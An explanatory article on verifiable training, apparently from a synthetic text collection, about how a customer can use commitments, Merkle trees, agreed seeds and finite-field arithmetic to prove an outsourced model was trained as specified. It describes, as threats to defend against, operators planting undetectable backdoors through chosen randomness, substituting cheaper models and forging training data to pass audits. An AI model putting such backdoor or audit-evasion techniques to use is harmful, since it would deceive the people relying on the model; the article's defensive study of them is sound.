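# Proving that an outsourced machine-learning training run was executed correctly

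## The trust problem in outsourced training

Verifiable training is a branch of applied cryptography that lets a customer check that another party, the operator, trained a model using the agreed procedure and data. The check takes far less work than training the model again. The usual setting is machine learning as a service (MLaaS), in which the operator rents out training, or the use of a trained model, on its own hardware.

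Suppose a hospital wants a model to predict which patients will need readmission. It has 100,000 records but very little computing power, so it sends the records to a cloud operator with a written specification: start from this base model, go through the data three times in batches of 100, use this learning rate, and add random noise of this size so that the finished model reveals nothing about any single patient. Some days later the operator returns an invoice and a file of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but the hospital could not observe the training.

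Services of roughly this kind exist. Tinker, from Thinking Machines, charges per million tokens of text and lets customers download saved copies of their weights, according to Sacra's market-research profile *Thinking Machines*. Other operators keep the weights and let customers use the tuned model only through an interface. OpenAI's fine-tuning service works that way, though OpenAI closed it in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it.

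### What the operator could do unseen

The simplest way for a provider to cheat is to do less training than the customer paid for. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who pays for three passes over 100,000 samples and gets a model trained with one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the work at the full price. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a server that bills for 10,000 training steps and runs 1,000, and notes that the customer can observe only that the model has the right dimensions. *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues) raises the possibility of a provider that does no training at all, claiming to adapt a model for each user but sending all of them the same base model.

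*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) sorts the ways an operator could cheat into seven families. The operator could skip steps, use smaller batches or a cheaper base model, forge records of the run, or tamper with individual updates, for instance to plant a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger). It could also rig the random numbers, use a learning rate or data other than those agreed, or rewrite the history of the run afterwards. The hospital also worries about its privacy noise, because only the operator can add it and the operator ordinarily has no immediate way to show that it did (Ray and El Jazmi, 2025, *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Machine-Learning*).

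Many of these deviations save money, which the operator keeps. Zhao and colleagues note that commercial platforms normally bill by the resources a job consumes, and nobody can know beforehand how many steps a model will need before it stops improving. A customer who orders training until that point therefore cannot tell from the invoice whether the number of steps is reasonable. The hospital fixed the number in its specification, so it knows what the invoice should show, but it still cannot see whether the operator did the work. Zhao and colleagues accordingly assume an operator that is "malicious but rational" and cheats only when it gains from it.

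That assumption is convenient because a fair chance of detection may be enough to deter someone who wants to save money. But it leaves out attackers with other motives. Jin and colleagues also allow for a compromised operator, and for an employee who slips poisoned examples into the training set and removes them after the run. Such a person does not care about the computing bill and may need to tamper with only a few steps. A cautious threat model (the list of things an attacker can do) therefore assumes that the operator controls every machine involved, knows exactly how the customer will check, and can use any strategy that a limited amount of computing power allows. Even under this model, a proof of correct execution does not protect the hospital if the records it sent were already poisoned, because an honest run will still learn from them.

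### What researchers have documented

The training attacks above are constructed examples, not incidents. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial resellers of access to well-known language models. It tested 24 endpoints, each of which claimed to serve a particular named model, with a fingerprinting method that sends chosen prompts and compares the answers with the known behavior of candidate models. Eleven failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official interface and about 37% through the resellers. According to the paper, a fingerprint match supports the suspicion of a substitute but does not prove it or establish what the reseller intended.

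More reputable channels are also inconsistent. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a statistical test to show that, in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers with a different distribution from that of the weights Meta had released. A provider can also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. No single response can reveal this, so the test in *API-TAIL* (2026) has to pool many responses to detect a substitute that handles 10% of the traffic.

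Many deviations are simply errors. Moonshot AI, which releases the weights of its Kimi models for others to run, found widespread differences between its own service and third-party ones. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrongly set sampling parameters caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Anthropic's Claude models between August and early September 2025, according to the company's account, which the software developer Willison (2025) quotes. Audits can also be wrong. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that when a provider places hidden instructions before the user's text, a text-based test can falsely flag an honest provider for substitution.

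It is unclear how much of this carries over to training. An inference auditor can send the same prompts to the official service and compare the answers, but the hospital has no other copy of its model to compare against. Public cases of a commercial operator caught skimping on a training run are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that operators train honestly, because customers have had no good way to catch them.

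### Why a test score does not settle it

The hospital should hold back 5,000 records and measure how well the model predicts them, because a model that had never seen the hospital's data would probably do badly. But the score measures the model's quality, not whether the operator followed the training procedure the hospital ordered. Jin and colleagues argue that an under-trained model can pass rough checks, although it is weaker on held-out data and rare cases. In the hospital's test, that weakness would show up only as a somewhat lower score. A backdoored model behaves normally on every input that lacks the trigger. An operator that left out the privacy noise would probably even deliver a model with a better score, since noise tends to reduce accuracy.

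The hospital also doesn't know what score to expect. Honest runs with different random seeds produce somewhat different results, and a disappointing score may come from difficult data as easily as from skipped training steps. The operator can supply a curve that shows the error falling smoothly over 3,000 steps, but the operator could have made it up.

Repeating the run would show whether it was executed correctly, provided that both runs do their arithmetic in exactly the same way. But a customer with the resources to repeat it would have had little need for the operator. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this lack of resources as the reason the field exists. Hiring a second operator to repeat the work doubles the cost, and if the two results disagree, the customer still has to find out which operator cheated.

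### Prover and verifier

Cryptography offers another solution. The operator sends the weights with a piece of data that it could not feasibly have produced unless the weights were the output of the agreed program on the agreed input. When the weights are that output, the computation is said to have computational integrity. The operator is the prover, and the customer is the verifier, who runs a short program that accepts or rejects. Cryptographers judge such a protocol by four properties.

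*Completeness* means that an honest prover succeeds. If the operator carried out all 3,000 steps as agreed, the hospital's program accepts.

*Soundness* means that a dishonest prover reliably fails. The soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false statement, whatever the prover tries. With a soundness error of $2^{-40}$, an operator that skipped an epoch would escape detection at most about once in a trillion attempts. Repeating a weak check can make it strong. If a cheating prover passes one round with probability at most 1/2, it passes 40 independent rounds with probability at most $2^{-40}$.

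*Succinctness* means that the proof is much shorter than the computation and much faster to check, say a fraction of a second for a run of several days. Ray and El Jazmi require that the verifier's work grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of steps, and that the prover's work grow only slightly faster than the number of steps itself. Logarithms grow very slowly. For a computation of 10 million steps the base-2 logarithm is about 23, and a computation twice as long adds one. (Ray and El Jazmi write that 23 queries would be enough to verify such a computation. That figure looks like the bare logarithm; the number of queries a verifier needs also depends on the soundness error it wants.)

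*Zero knowledge* means the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. The hospital could pass the proof to a regulator, who would learn that the training followed the specification but nothing about any patient. The proof does not hide the records from the operator, who needs them for the training. Ray and El Jazmi consider the property optional between the hospital and the operator, because both already hold the data and the model, but useful once a third party wants to check the training.

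Strictly speaking, a *proof* is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an *argument* is sound only against provers with limited power, because it relies on a problem they cannot solve in practice. Practical systems with short, quickly checked proofs are almost always arguments, though they are still called proofs. The difference matters little to the hospital as long as the underlying problem stays hard. A cloud operator has a lot of hardware, but no data centre on Earth could carry out an attack that takes $2^{128}$ operations.

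### What a training run computes

Training starts with a measure of error, the loss $L$, which is large when the model's predictions on a set of examples are far from the right answers. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes small steps the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t; B_t)$$

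Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the batch of examples for the current step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A model with a single weight, $w$, illustrates the mechanism. It predicts $y$ as $wx$, its loss is $(wx-y)^2$, and its batch contains one example, $x=2$ and $y=6$. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $2x(wx-y)$. Starting from $w=1$ with a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$, the slope is $4\times(2-6)=-16$, so the new weight is $1+1.6=2.6$. At the next step, the slope is $4\times(5.2-6)=-3.2$ and the weight becomes 2.92. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3, which fits the example exactly. A customer who receives the number 2.92 cannot tell whether the operator took two steps from 1, reached it another way, or typed it in.

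The hospital's order works the same way with millions or billions of weights. Its 100,000 records in batches of 100 make 1,000 steps for each pass over the data, or *epoch*, so three epochs make 3,000 steps. Each step begins where the last one ended, so checking step 2,000 requires the result of step 1,999. That result includes more than the weights. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia and colleagues also record the running averages of past gradients kept by the optimiser (the update rule, usually more elaborate than the formula above), the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place reached in the data. If any of these is missing, training can continue differently even though the weights look right.

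### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Hash functions prevent a dishonest operator from changing its account of the run to suit the customer's questions after hearing them. A cryptographic hash function $H$ quickly turns data of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits. Changing one character of the input produces an output that looks unrelated. Some different inputs must share an output, since there are more inputs than outputs, but for a good function nobody can find such a pair. For a 256-bit hash, the best general attack takes about $2^{128}$ attempts.

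A *commitment* uses this to fix a piece of data without showing it. The operator draws a random string, the salt, joins it to the data and publishes the hash:

$$c = H(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{salt})$$

The operator later opens the commitment by revealing the data and salt, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with $c$. The operator cannot open $c$ to different data unless it can find two inputs with the same hash. The salt keeps the data secret until the operator opens the commitment. Without it, someone who knew the commitment held one of 70,000 diagnosis codes could hash them all and see which matched.

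The operator can commit to invented weights as easily as to real ones, and Xia and colleagues stress that a valid hash alone does not certify that any training step took place. But the commitment holds the operator to a single account of the run, which the customer can then examine.

Opening an ordinary commitment means handing over all the data, which is a nuisance when the data are 100,000 records and the question concerns one of them. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. With eight records it looks like this:

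```
                   root
            /                \
        h1234                h5678
       /     \              /     \
     h12     h34          h56     h78
    /   \   /   \        /   \   /   \
   h1   h2 h3   h4      h5   h6 h7   h8
```

The bottom row, h1 to h8, contains the hashes of the eight records, salted where secrecy matters. Each higher hash is computed from the two below it, so h56 is the hash of h5 joined to h6. The root commits to all eight records.

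Suppose the verifier asks for record 5. The prover sends the record and the hashes h6, h78 and h1234. The verifier hashes the record to get h5, combines it with h6 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the root, record 5 is the one the prover committed to. A false record would pass only if the prover had found two inputs with the same hash somewhere along this path. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the answer. The hospital's 100,000 records need 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes in total. In the *ReplayAudit* protocol, the customer publishes the root of its dataset before training begins, so neither side can later dispute which records belonged to the order.

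### Arithmetic modulo a prime

The proofs use arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a prime $p$, keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by $p$. If $p=17$, then $9+12=21$ becomes 4, and $5\times7=35$ becomes 1. Because 5 times 7 gives 1, dividing by 5 is the same as multiplying by 7. So $3/5$ is $3\times7=21$, which becomes 4. Multiplying back gives $5\times4=20$, which becomes 3. When $p$ is prime, every number except 0 has another number, or sometimes itself, that it can be multiplied by to give 1. (Modulo 15 this fails, since no multiple of 5 leaves remainder 1.) Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 17 therefore always give a number from 0 to 16, with no rounding. Such a system is called a finite field.

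Fields matter here because a polynomial of degree $d$ over a field has at most $d$ zeros, unless all its coefficients are zero. Applying this to the difference of two distinct polynomials of degree at most $d$ shows that they agree at no more than $d$ of the field's $p$ points. A verifier who compares them at one random point therefore misses the difference with probability at most $d/p$, which is about $2^{-41}$ for a degree of about a million ($2^{20}$) and a prime near $2^{61}$. If a prover can pack a million values of a computation into one polynomial, a single comparison at a random point replaces a million separate ones, and this accounts for a large part of the reduction in the verifier's work.

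The size of the primes depends on the proof system. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of proving overhead by the three researchers who built *ReplayAudit*, gives sizes of about 256 bits for systems that use elliptic curves and 31 to 64 bits for some recent ones. Arithmetic modulo a prime of either size is unlike the arithmetic of training on a graphics processor, which uses short floating-point numbers and rounds after nearly every operation. The survey lists this mismatch first among the reasons that proving a neural-network computation takes several orders of magnitude more computation than running it.

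## What a proof of training states

Before an operator turns a training run into equations, it must agree with the customer on what the equations should prove. A program can't check a claim as vague as "the operator trained the model properly." Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) give a more exact statement in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*: the prover holds a model that matches one commitment and a dataset that matches another, and a stated algorithm produces that model from that dataset.

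### The relation

Cryptographers write a statement like this as a *relation*, a set of conditions that connect public values, which both sides can see, with a *witness*, which only the prover has to hold. In the hospital's order the public values are the training program $P$, the random seed $\rho$ and three commitments: $c_D$ to the dataset, $c_0$ to the starting weights and $c_T$ to the final ones. The witness consists of the dataset $D$, the salts $r$, and all the weights $w_t$ and optimiser states $s_t$ along the way. The relation holds if

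$$c_D=\mathrm{Com}(D;r_D),\qquad c_0=\mathrm{Com}(w_0;r_0),\qquad c_T=\mathrm{Com}(w_T;r_T)$$

and, for every step $t$ from 0 to $T-1$,

$$B_t=\mathrm{Select}(D,\rho,t),\qquad (w_{t+1},s_{t+1})=\mathrm{Step}(w_t,s_t,B_t,\rho).$$

Com is the commitment function, and Select is the rule that picks each batch. Step is one full update, which computes the predictions and the gradient, adds the privacy noise, and produces the new weights. The program $P$ defines Select and Step and sets $s_0$, normally to zeros. For a model with a million weights, the hospital's 3,000 steps put three billion weight values into the witness, in addition to the gradients.

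These conditions constrain only values, not when the operator did the work, on what hardware or in what order. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this for XGBoost, a popular method that builds a model out of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The prover trains in the usual order, but the proof checks each tree from its leaves upward and all the trees in parallel. The checks pass exactly when the model is the one that training would have produced.

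The proof must show that the prover *holds* the dataset, because a proof that a suitable dataset merely exists would be worth very little. Possible datasets far outnumber hashes, so any string an operator might type in as $c_D$ almost certainly matches some dataset, though nobody could find that dataset. Melissaris and colleagues require *knowledge soundness*, which means that any prover that convinces the verifier must know a dataset and a model that satisfy the relation. Formally, an efficient procedure must be able to extract them from the prover.

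### The formal definition

Garg and colleagues start from a public learning algorithm $C$ that receives its random numbers as an input:

$$\text{model}=C(\text{data},\text{rand}).$$

Once the data and the random numbers are fixed, only one model is correct. A proof of training consists of three procedures. *Commit* takes the data and random numbers and returns a commitment $\sigma$. *Prove* takes the same inputs and returns the model, a commitment $\sigma'$ to it and a proof $\pi$. *Verify* receives only $\sigma$, $\sigma'$ and $\pi$, and outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject.

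*Correctness* is completeness under another name, and here it must hold with probability 1.

The definition of *soundness* gives an attacker the data, the random numbers and an honestly made $\sigma$, and lets it produce any model, commitment and proof. The probability that Verify accepts a model other than $C(\text{data},\text{rand})$ must be negligible. The formula as printed does not require the attacker's commitment to open to the attacker's model, so an attacker could technically win by pairing an honest proof with an arbitrary model. This omission is surely unintended. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) fixes it by using a commitment that covers the data, the randomness and the model, and by counting an accepted proof with an invalid commitment as a break.

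The attacker in this definition doesn't choose the data. Garg and colleagues assume an honest commitment to the dataset, an assumption that matters when the operator supplies the records.

*Zero knowledge* requires a simulator, a program that receives neither the data nor the model and still produces triples $(\sigma,\sigma',\pi)$ that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. Since such triples can be produced without the data, the verifier cannot learn anything about the data from the real ones. The simulator can do things a real prover cannot, such as control the verifier's random challenges, so its existence doesn't help a dishonest prover.

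The training specification stays public under this definition, including the architecture, the learning rate and the number of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose to hide the architecture as well. In their design, which nobody has yet built, the trainer publishes a single value before the run:

$$h=H\big(H(\text{architecture})\,\|\,\text{MerkleRoot}(D)\,\|\,\text{MerkleRoot}(w_0)\big).$$

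Garg and colleagues add efficiency requirements. If training takes time $T$, the proof's size must grow more slowly than $T$ and the prover's work no faster than $T\log T$, while the verifier's work may grow in proportion to $T$. The verifier's limit is much looser than succinctness usually requires, so a protocol could meet it and still leave the customer with as much work as the training itself.

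### Whose data and whose model

The hospital and the operator can do without zero knowledge, since both hold the data and the model. Garg and colleagues mention a version of their definition in which the model is not hidden. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about audits of openly available models, where a more efficient proof system without zero knowledge is enough and the prover can skip the commitments to the weights.

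The hospital must compute $c_D$ from its own records. If it accepted the operator's value, the operator could prove correct training on an invented dataset. The hospital must also check that the weights file it receives is the one the proof covers. Hashing takes time proportional to the size of the data, regardless of the number of training steps, so this part of the hospital's work isn't succinct.

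Garg and colleagues ran their tests on a dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB in all. One core of an ordinary processor should take between two and fifteen seconds to hash it with the standard hash function SHA-256. But training the simple statistical model in their test took about one second, so a customer with that job would do better to train the model without outsourcing it. Hashing the data is worthwhile when the model is large or the training goes over the same records many times.

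The choice of hash function also affects how much computation the operator and the customer each do. The operator's proof must show that each batch belongs to $c_D$, and SHA-256 shuffles bits in ways that take many operations to express in field arithmetic. Designers often prefer functions such as Poseidon, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use for the intermediate values of the run. Poseidon takes less computation to prove but is much slower than SHA-256 on an ordinary processor, so a customer who has to hash with it takes on part of the work the operator saves.

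Now suppose that a lender trains a credit model on its own customers' records, and a regulator asks how it was trained. The operator is then proving a claim about its own model to an outsider. Garg and colleagues have such cases in mind, along with companies that want to rebut accusations of model theft. Both the final weights and the data must now stay secret, so the salts become essential and the proof has to be zero-knowledge. The regulator has less to compute, since it hashes nothing and reads only the proof and a few commitments. But the lender now supplies $c_D$, and the regulator cannot tell from that string whether the lender trained on real loan records or invented ones.

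### What the parties must settle before the run

A valid proof means little if the operator can still choose some of the inputs. The single-weight model from the previous section shows how much freedom the starting weights alone would give. One step on the example $x=2$, $y=6$ with a learning rate of 0.1 turns a weight $w$ into $0.2w+2.4$. Suppose the operator wants to deliver a weight of 10, far from the correct value of 3. Working backward, it finds that 38 becomes 10 after one step and that 178 becomes 38. It then declares a starting weight of 178, takes two correct steps and proves them, and every equation in the relation holds.

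Nobody can run a large network backward so easily, but an operator may not need to. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs backdoors that persist through further training by gradient descent. An operator free to choose the base model could plant such a backdoor and then train honestly. The hospital should therefore identify its base model by a hash. The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), which records a run for later spot checks, gives the verifier the full initial state, including the optimiser's. An operator that could choose the optimiser's initial running averages could use them to push the weights in a direction it likes.

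The order of the batches also affects the result. A second example, $x=1$ and $y=1$, turns $w$ into $0.8w+0.2$. Starting from $w=1$, the first example followed by the second gives 2.28, and the reverse order gives 2.6. A relation that only required every batch to come from the dataset would also accept a run that used the same 100 records 3,000 times. For data that the training reuses, Garg and colleagues describe a permutation check, which proves that one list is a reordering of another. When training adds noise for privacy, the privacy guarantee usually also depends on choosing records at random, and *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) notes that a verifier of such an update would have to determine that its records were chosen this way.

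If the hospital had asked for training until the error stopped improving, instead of a fixed 3,000 steps, the program would need to specify which held-out records to use, how often to measure the error, and how many measurements without improvement to allow. Otherwise, the operator could stop at whichever step suited it and truthfully prove that it had taken that many. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that doesn't require the number of steps to be set in advance, so a proof can accommodate a stopping rule, though the customer still has to write that rule.

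### Why the operator should not choose the seed

The random seed usually determines every random choice in the program: the shuffling of the records, the noise, and the starting weights if there is no base model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud describe a way for a trainer to verifiably commit to its seed in advance. A commitment prevents the operator from changing the seed later, but on its own it doesn't prevent the operator from searching for a convenient seed beforehand. Suppose the operator wants a certain record to fall in the last batch. A random shuffle puts it there with probability 100/100,000, so the operator needs about a thousand trial shuffles on average, and shuffling takes almost no compute compared with training.

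Goldwasser and colleagues found a more serious problem, in which an operator runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers. Their main example is Random Fourier Features, a method that passes each input through randomly drawn wave functions and fits a simple classifier to the results. They show how to draw those functions so that the classifier contains a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key flip the output for any input by changing that input slightly. In their illustration, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier, and the provider later sells applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

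Under a standard assumption about the hardness of lattice problems, no efficient test can distinguish this backdoored classifier from a clean one, even if the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer and leave open whether other popular training methods are vulnerable. A proof of training would catch an operator that edited the weights after the run. It would not catch this attack if the operator supplied the random numbers, because the operator would have executed the training correctly with those numbers.

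One partial defence is to have the program derive all its random numbers from a short seed, using a hash function. The operator then cannot feasibly find a seed that produces numbers it has crafted. It can still try different seeds until one gives a result it likes, as in the shuffling example, and preventing that requires somebody else to contribute to the seed.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the verifier supplies the randomness, the prover shows that it sampled correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate it together. In the hospital's case the first is the simplest, and Garg and colleagues say that their protocol can adapt to it directly. Where neither side trusts the other to choose, two parties can generate the seed jointly:

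1. The operator draws a random string $a$ and sends a commitment to it.
2. The customer draws a random string $b$ and sends it openly.
3. The program uses the seed $\rho=H(a\,\|\,b)$.

The operator chose $a$ before seeing $b$, and the customer chose $b$ without knowing $a$, so neither could steer the result. The operator can also keep $a$ secret, in which case $\rho$ moves into the witness and the training proof also covers the equation in the third line. Secrecy is useful when the seed generates privacy noise, since anyone who knew the seed could subtract the noise. Both sides should settle the program and the dataset before the exchange, or an operator with its own data could tailor the records to the seed. An operator that dislikes the outcome may claim that its machine crashed and ask for a fresh $b$, which the customer should refuse.

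A seed that both sides know also lets the verifier recompute parts of the run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a batch sampler with a public mode, in which anyone can replay the selection, and a private mode that hides which records the operator used.

A more serious limit, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, is that such remedies only help when the provider contributes nothing but computing power. If the hospital also wanted the provider's expertise and let it choose the architecture and settings, the hospital would have no specification of its own to check the run against.

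### Real records and authorised records

A training run executed correctly on bad data produces a bad model, but the proof is still valid. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) separates computational integrity from data integrity, which concerns whether a program's input came from the stated source. Data integrity does not guarantee that the input is accurate, so a system can show that a weather report came from a particular website but not that the report is correct.

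Luck and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which a provider learns which data an auditor will use to test the model, forges a training set to suit, and then trains honestly on it. In one experiment the model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but scored only 30% on new samples from the same distribution. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not expose the forgery. This version of the attack is a concern for the regulator facing the lender, but not for the hospital, which supplies the records itself. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes an authenticated dataset, which the prover cannot craft, replace or modify, and describes this assumption as consistent with the existing literature on proofs of training.

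Someone has to vouch for the training data, and the proof can show that they did. Suppose a credit bureau publishes the root $c_A$ of a Merkle tree of authorised records. The relation then also requires every record in $D$ to have a path of hashes leading to $c_A$. The paths are part of the witness, so the regulator learns that all the lender's records are authorised without learning which ones they are.

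Signatures can do the same job. Garg and colleagues suggest that the source of the data could sign it and the prover could show that it knows valid signatures, which would take far less computation than proving the training. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses signed metadata for a dataset as a whole. This can show that a model was trained on an approved collection, but not whether a particular record was in it.

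*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a Delft master's thesis, describes a proof that covers individual records. In its example, a bank suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer data. The bank publishes a commitment to its records. The company proves that it trained correctly on its own committed dataset and shows, for each record in that dataset, whether the record is in the bank's set. Each membership check adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds, so checking a dataset of the hospital's size would add 2 GB and 7.5 minutes.

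Sharma also points out that nothing in the protocol yet proves that the training and membership parts use the same data table. The training part uses commitments to the table's columns, and the membership part uses commitments to its rows. A dishonest company could commit to the rows of a legitimate table but train on the columns of another table containing stolen data.

Proofs that a record is absent can also miss a copy with a few altered characters, because they compare hashes. Melissaris and colleagues mention the exclusion of copyrighted material as an application of such proofs, and Liu and Sharma's system answers queries about both inclusion and exclusion.

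### Other runs and later predictions

The relation describes a single run, so the lender could train 50 models with different settings, test each for fairness and present a valid proof for one that passed. If an unfair model passes the test by luck one time in 20, the chance that at least one of 50 unfair models passes is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The hospital's order doesn't have this problem if the parties have settled the data, program, starting weights and seed, because every correct run then gives the same result.

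The lender has more freedom, since it also chooses the data and the program. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that trainers post their commitments on a public ledger before they start. That would expose later changes, but the regulator would also need to know how many runs the lender had registered and whether it had carried out any unregistered ones.

A proof of training also doesn't oblige anyone to use the model afterwards. The hospital runs its own copy. The lender's applicants only see an answer, and the lender could have replaced the model the day after the audit. The commitment $c_T$ can prevent this. For a prediction $y$ on an input $x$, the lender proves a smaller relation,

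$$c_T=\mathrm{Com}(w_T;r_T),\qquad y=f(w_T,x),$$

where $f$ is the model's calculation of an output from an input. Since the lender cannot open $c_T$ to two different sets of weights, the two proofs together show that the prediction came from the model that the training produced. Luck and colleagues describe this arrangement for an insurer that decides claims with a private model. *Holding Secrets Accountable* defines a matching proof of inference in which $x$ and $y$ can stay behind commitments too.

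The lender doesn't have to commit to the weights again for each proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proves the results of evaluating a finished language model, computes the weight commitment once and reuses it, so only the commitments to input-dependent values are new each time. Each prediction an applicant wants to check still needs its own proof, and all the proofs have to encode the weights in the same way. *zkLLMPoT* uses a copy of the weights rounded to integers. A deployed model normally runs on floating-point numbers, so a proof about the integer copy does not strictly cover it.

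## Writing a training step as equations over a finite field

A training program works with numbers such as 0.5 and −1.25, but a proof system works with whole numbers modulo a prime. Before proving anything, the operator has to rewrite the program as polynomial equations over a finite field, a step called *arithmetisation*. The equations must hold for the values from an honest run and fail for all others, because a dishonest operator can submit any values that satisfy them.

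### Real numbers as integers

A *fixed-point number* stores a real number as a multiple of a small fixed unit. If the unit is 1/16, the *scale* is 16, so 0.5 becomes 8 and 1.5 becomes 24. (It is also possible to prove floating-point arithmetic directly, but this takes many more equations.)

A finite field has no negative numbers, but $p-a$ serves as $-a$, because adding $a$ to it gives $p$, which equals 0 in the field. Garg and colleagues therefore treat every field element above $p/2$ as negative. The examples below use $p=8191$, which is far too small for real use but keeps the numbers readable. The elements 0 to 4095 represent themselves, and 4096 to 8190 represent −4095 to −1, so −20 is stored as 8171.

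Multiplication, unlike addition, requires an adjustment. The product of 0.5 and 1.5 is 0.75, which should be stored as 12, but multiplying the stored integers gives $8\times24=192$. This is 16 times too large because both factors were multiplied by 16 when they were stored. After every such multiplication, the program has to divide by 16 and drop the fraction, a step called *truncation*. Otherwise the scale grows each time. After 14 multiplications at scale 16, the number 1 would be stored as $2^{60}$, which is too large for a positive number modulo $2^{61}-1$.

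Division in the field never rounds, so the prover instead supplies a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$, which must satisfy $v=16q+r$.

### One gradient step in integers

Take the earlier one-weight model, which predicts $y$ as $wx$, but halve its loss to $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, so that the slope is $x(wx-y)$. With $x=1.5$, $y=2$, $w=0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.25, the slope is $1.5\times(0.75-2)=-1.875$ and the new weight is $0.5+0.46875=0.96875$. At scale 16, the inputs become $x=24$, $y=32$, $w=8$ and $\eta=4$. If truncation always rounds down, the step looks like this:

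| Quantity | Exact value | Calculation with integers | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.75 | 8 × 24 = 192 = 16 × 12 + 0 | 12 (0.75) |
| Error | −1.25 | 12 − 32 = −20 | −20 (−1.25) |
| Slope | −1.875 | −20 × 24 = −480 = 16 × (−30) + 0 | −30 (−1.875) |
| Update | −0.46875 | 4 × (−30) = −120 = 16 × (−8) + 8 | −8 (−0.5) |
| New weight | 0.96875 | 8 − (−8) = 16 | 16 (1.0) |

The first two truncations leave no remainder. The third rounds −120/16 = −7.5 down to −8, so the new weight is 1.0.

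The correct weight would be 15.5 units, which cannot be stored exactly at this scale, so some rounding rules give a higher weight and others a lower one. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) rounds to the nearest integer by checking $2v+c=2cq+r$ with $0\le r<2c$, where $c$ is the divisor. With $v=-120$ and $c=16$, this gives $q=-7$ and a new weight of 15 units, or 0.9375. Rounding down after the subtraction, rather than before it, also gives 15, because $16\times8+120=248=16\times15+8$. The agreed program therefore has to fix both the rounding rule and the order of operations, or an honest operator could compute a weight that its own proof cannot support.

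Rounding can also stop training. If the operator repeats the step on the same example, the weight goes from 8 to 16, 19, 21 and 22, then stays at 22 (1.375), although 4/3 would fit the example exactly. At 22 the slope is stored as 1, and multiplying it by the learning rate gives 4/16, which truncates to zero. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that training needs more precision than inference because learning rates are small. In their tests, rounding to the nearest integer improved accuracy by up to 11% over ordinary integer division.

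A larger scale helps too. At scale 32, the first step gives 31, which is exactly 0.96875. But in systems that truncate with lookup tables, the tables grow with the scale, so more precision makes proving slower. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved a training step on one image for MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, in 47.5 seconds at scale $2^{12}$ and 328.3 seconds at $2^{15}$. Verification took about 10 milliseconds in both cases.

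### Why remainders and quotients need range checks

The third truncation in the example has to satisfy

$$-120 = 16q+r \pmod{8191}.$$

The correct solution is $q=-8$ and $r=8$. To deliver a weight of 10 instead, stored as 160, the operator can set $q=8-160=-152$ and $r=2312$. The equation still holds, since $16\times(-152)+2312=-120$. The operator can choose a matching $r$ for any $q$, so the new weight can be any of the field's 8,191 elements.

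A *range check* closes this gap by proving that $r$ lies between 0 and 15. One way is to have the prover supply four further values and to require

$$r=b_0+2b_1+4b_2+8b_3,\qquad b_i(b_i-1)=0.$$

In a field, a product is zero only if one of its factors is, so each $b_i$ must be 0 or 1. The correct remainder, 8, has the bits 0, 0, 0 and 1, but 2312 is too large to write with four bits.

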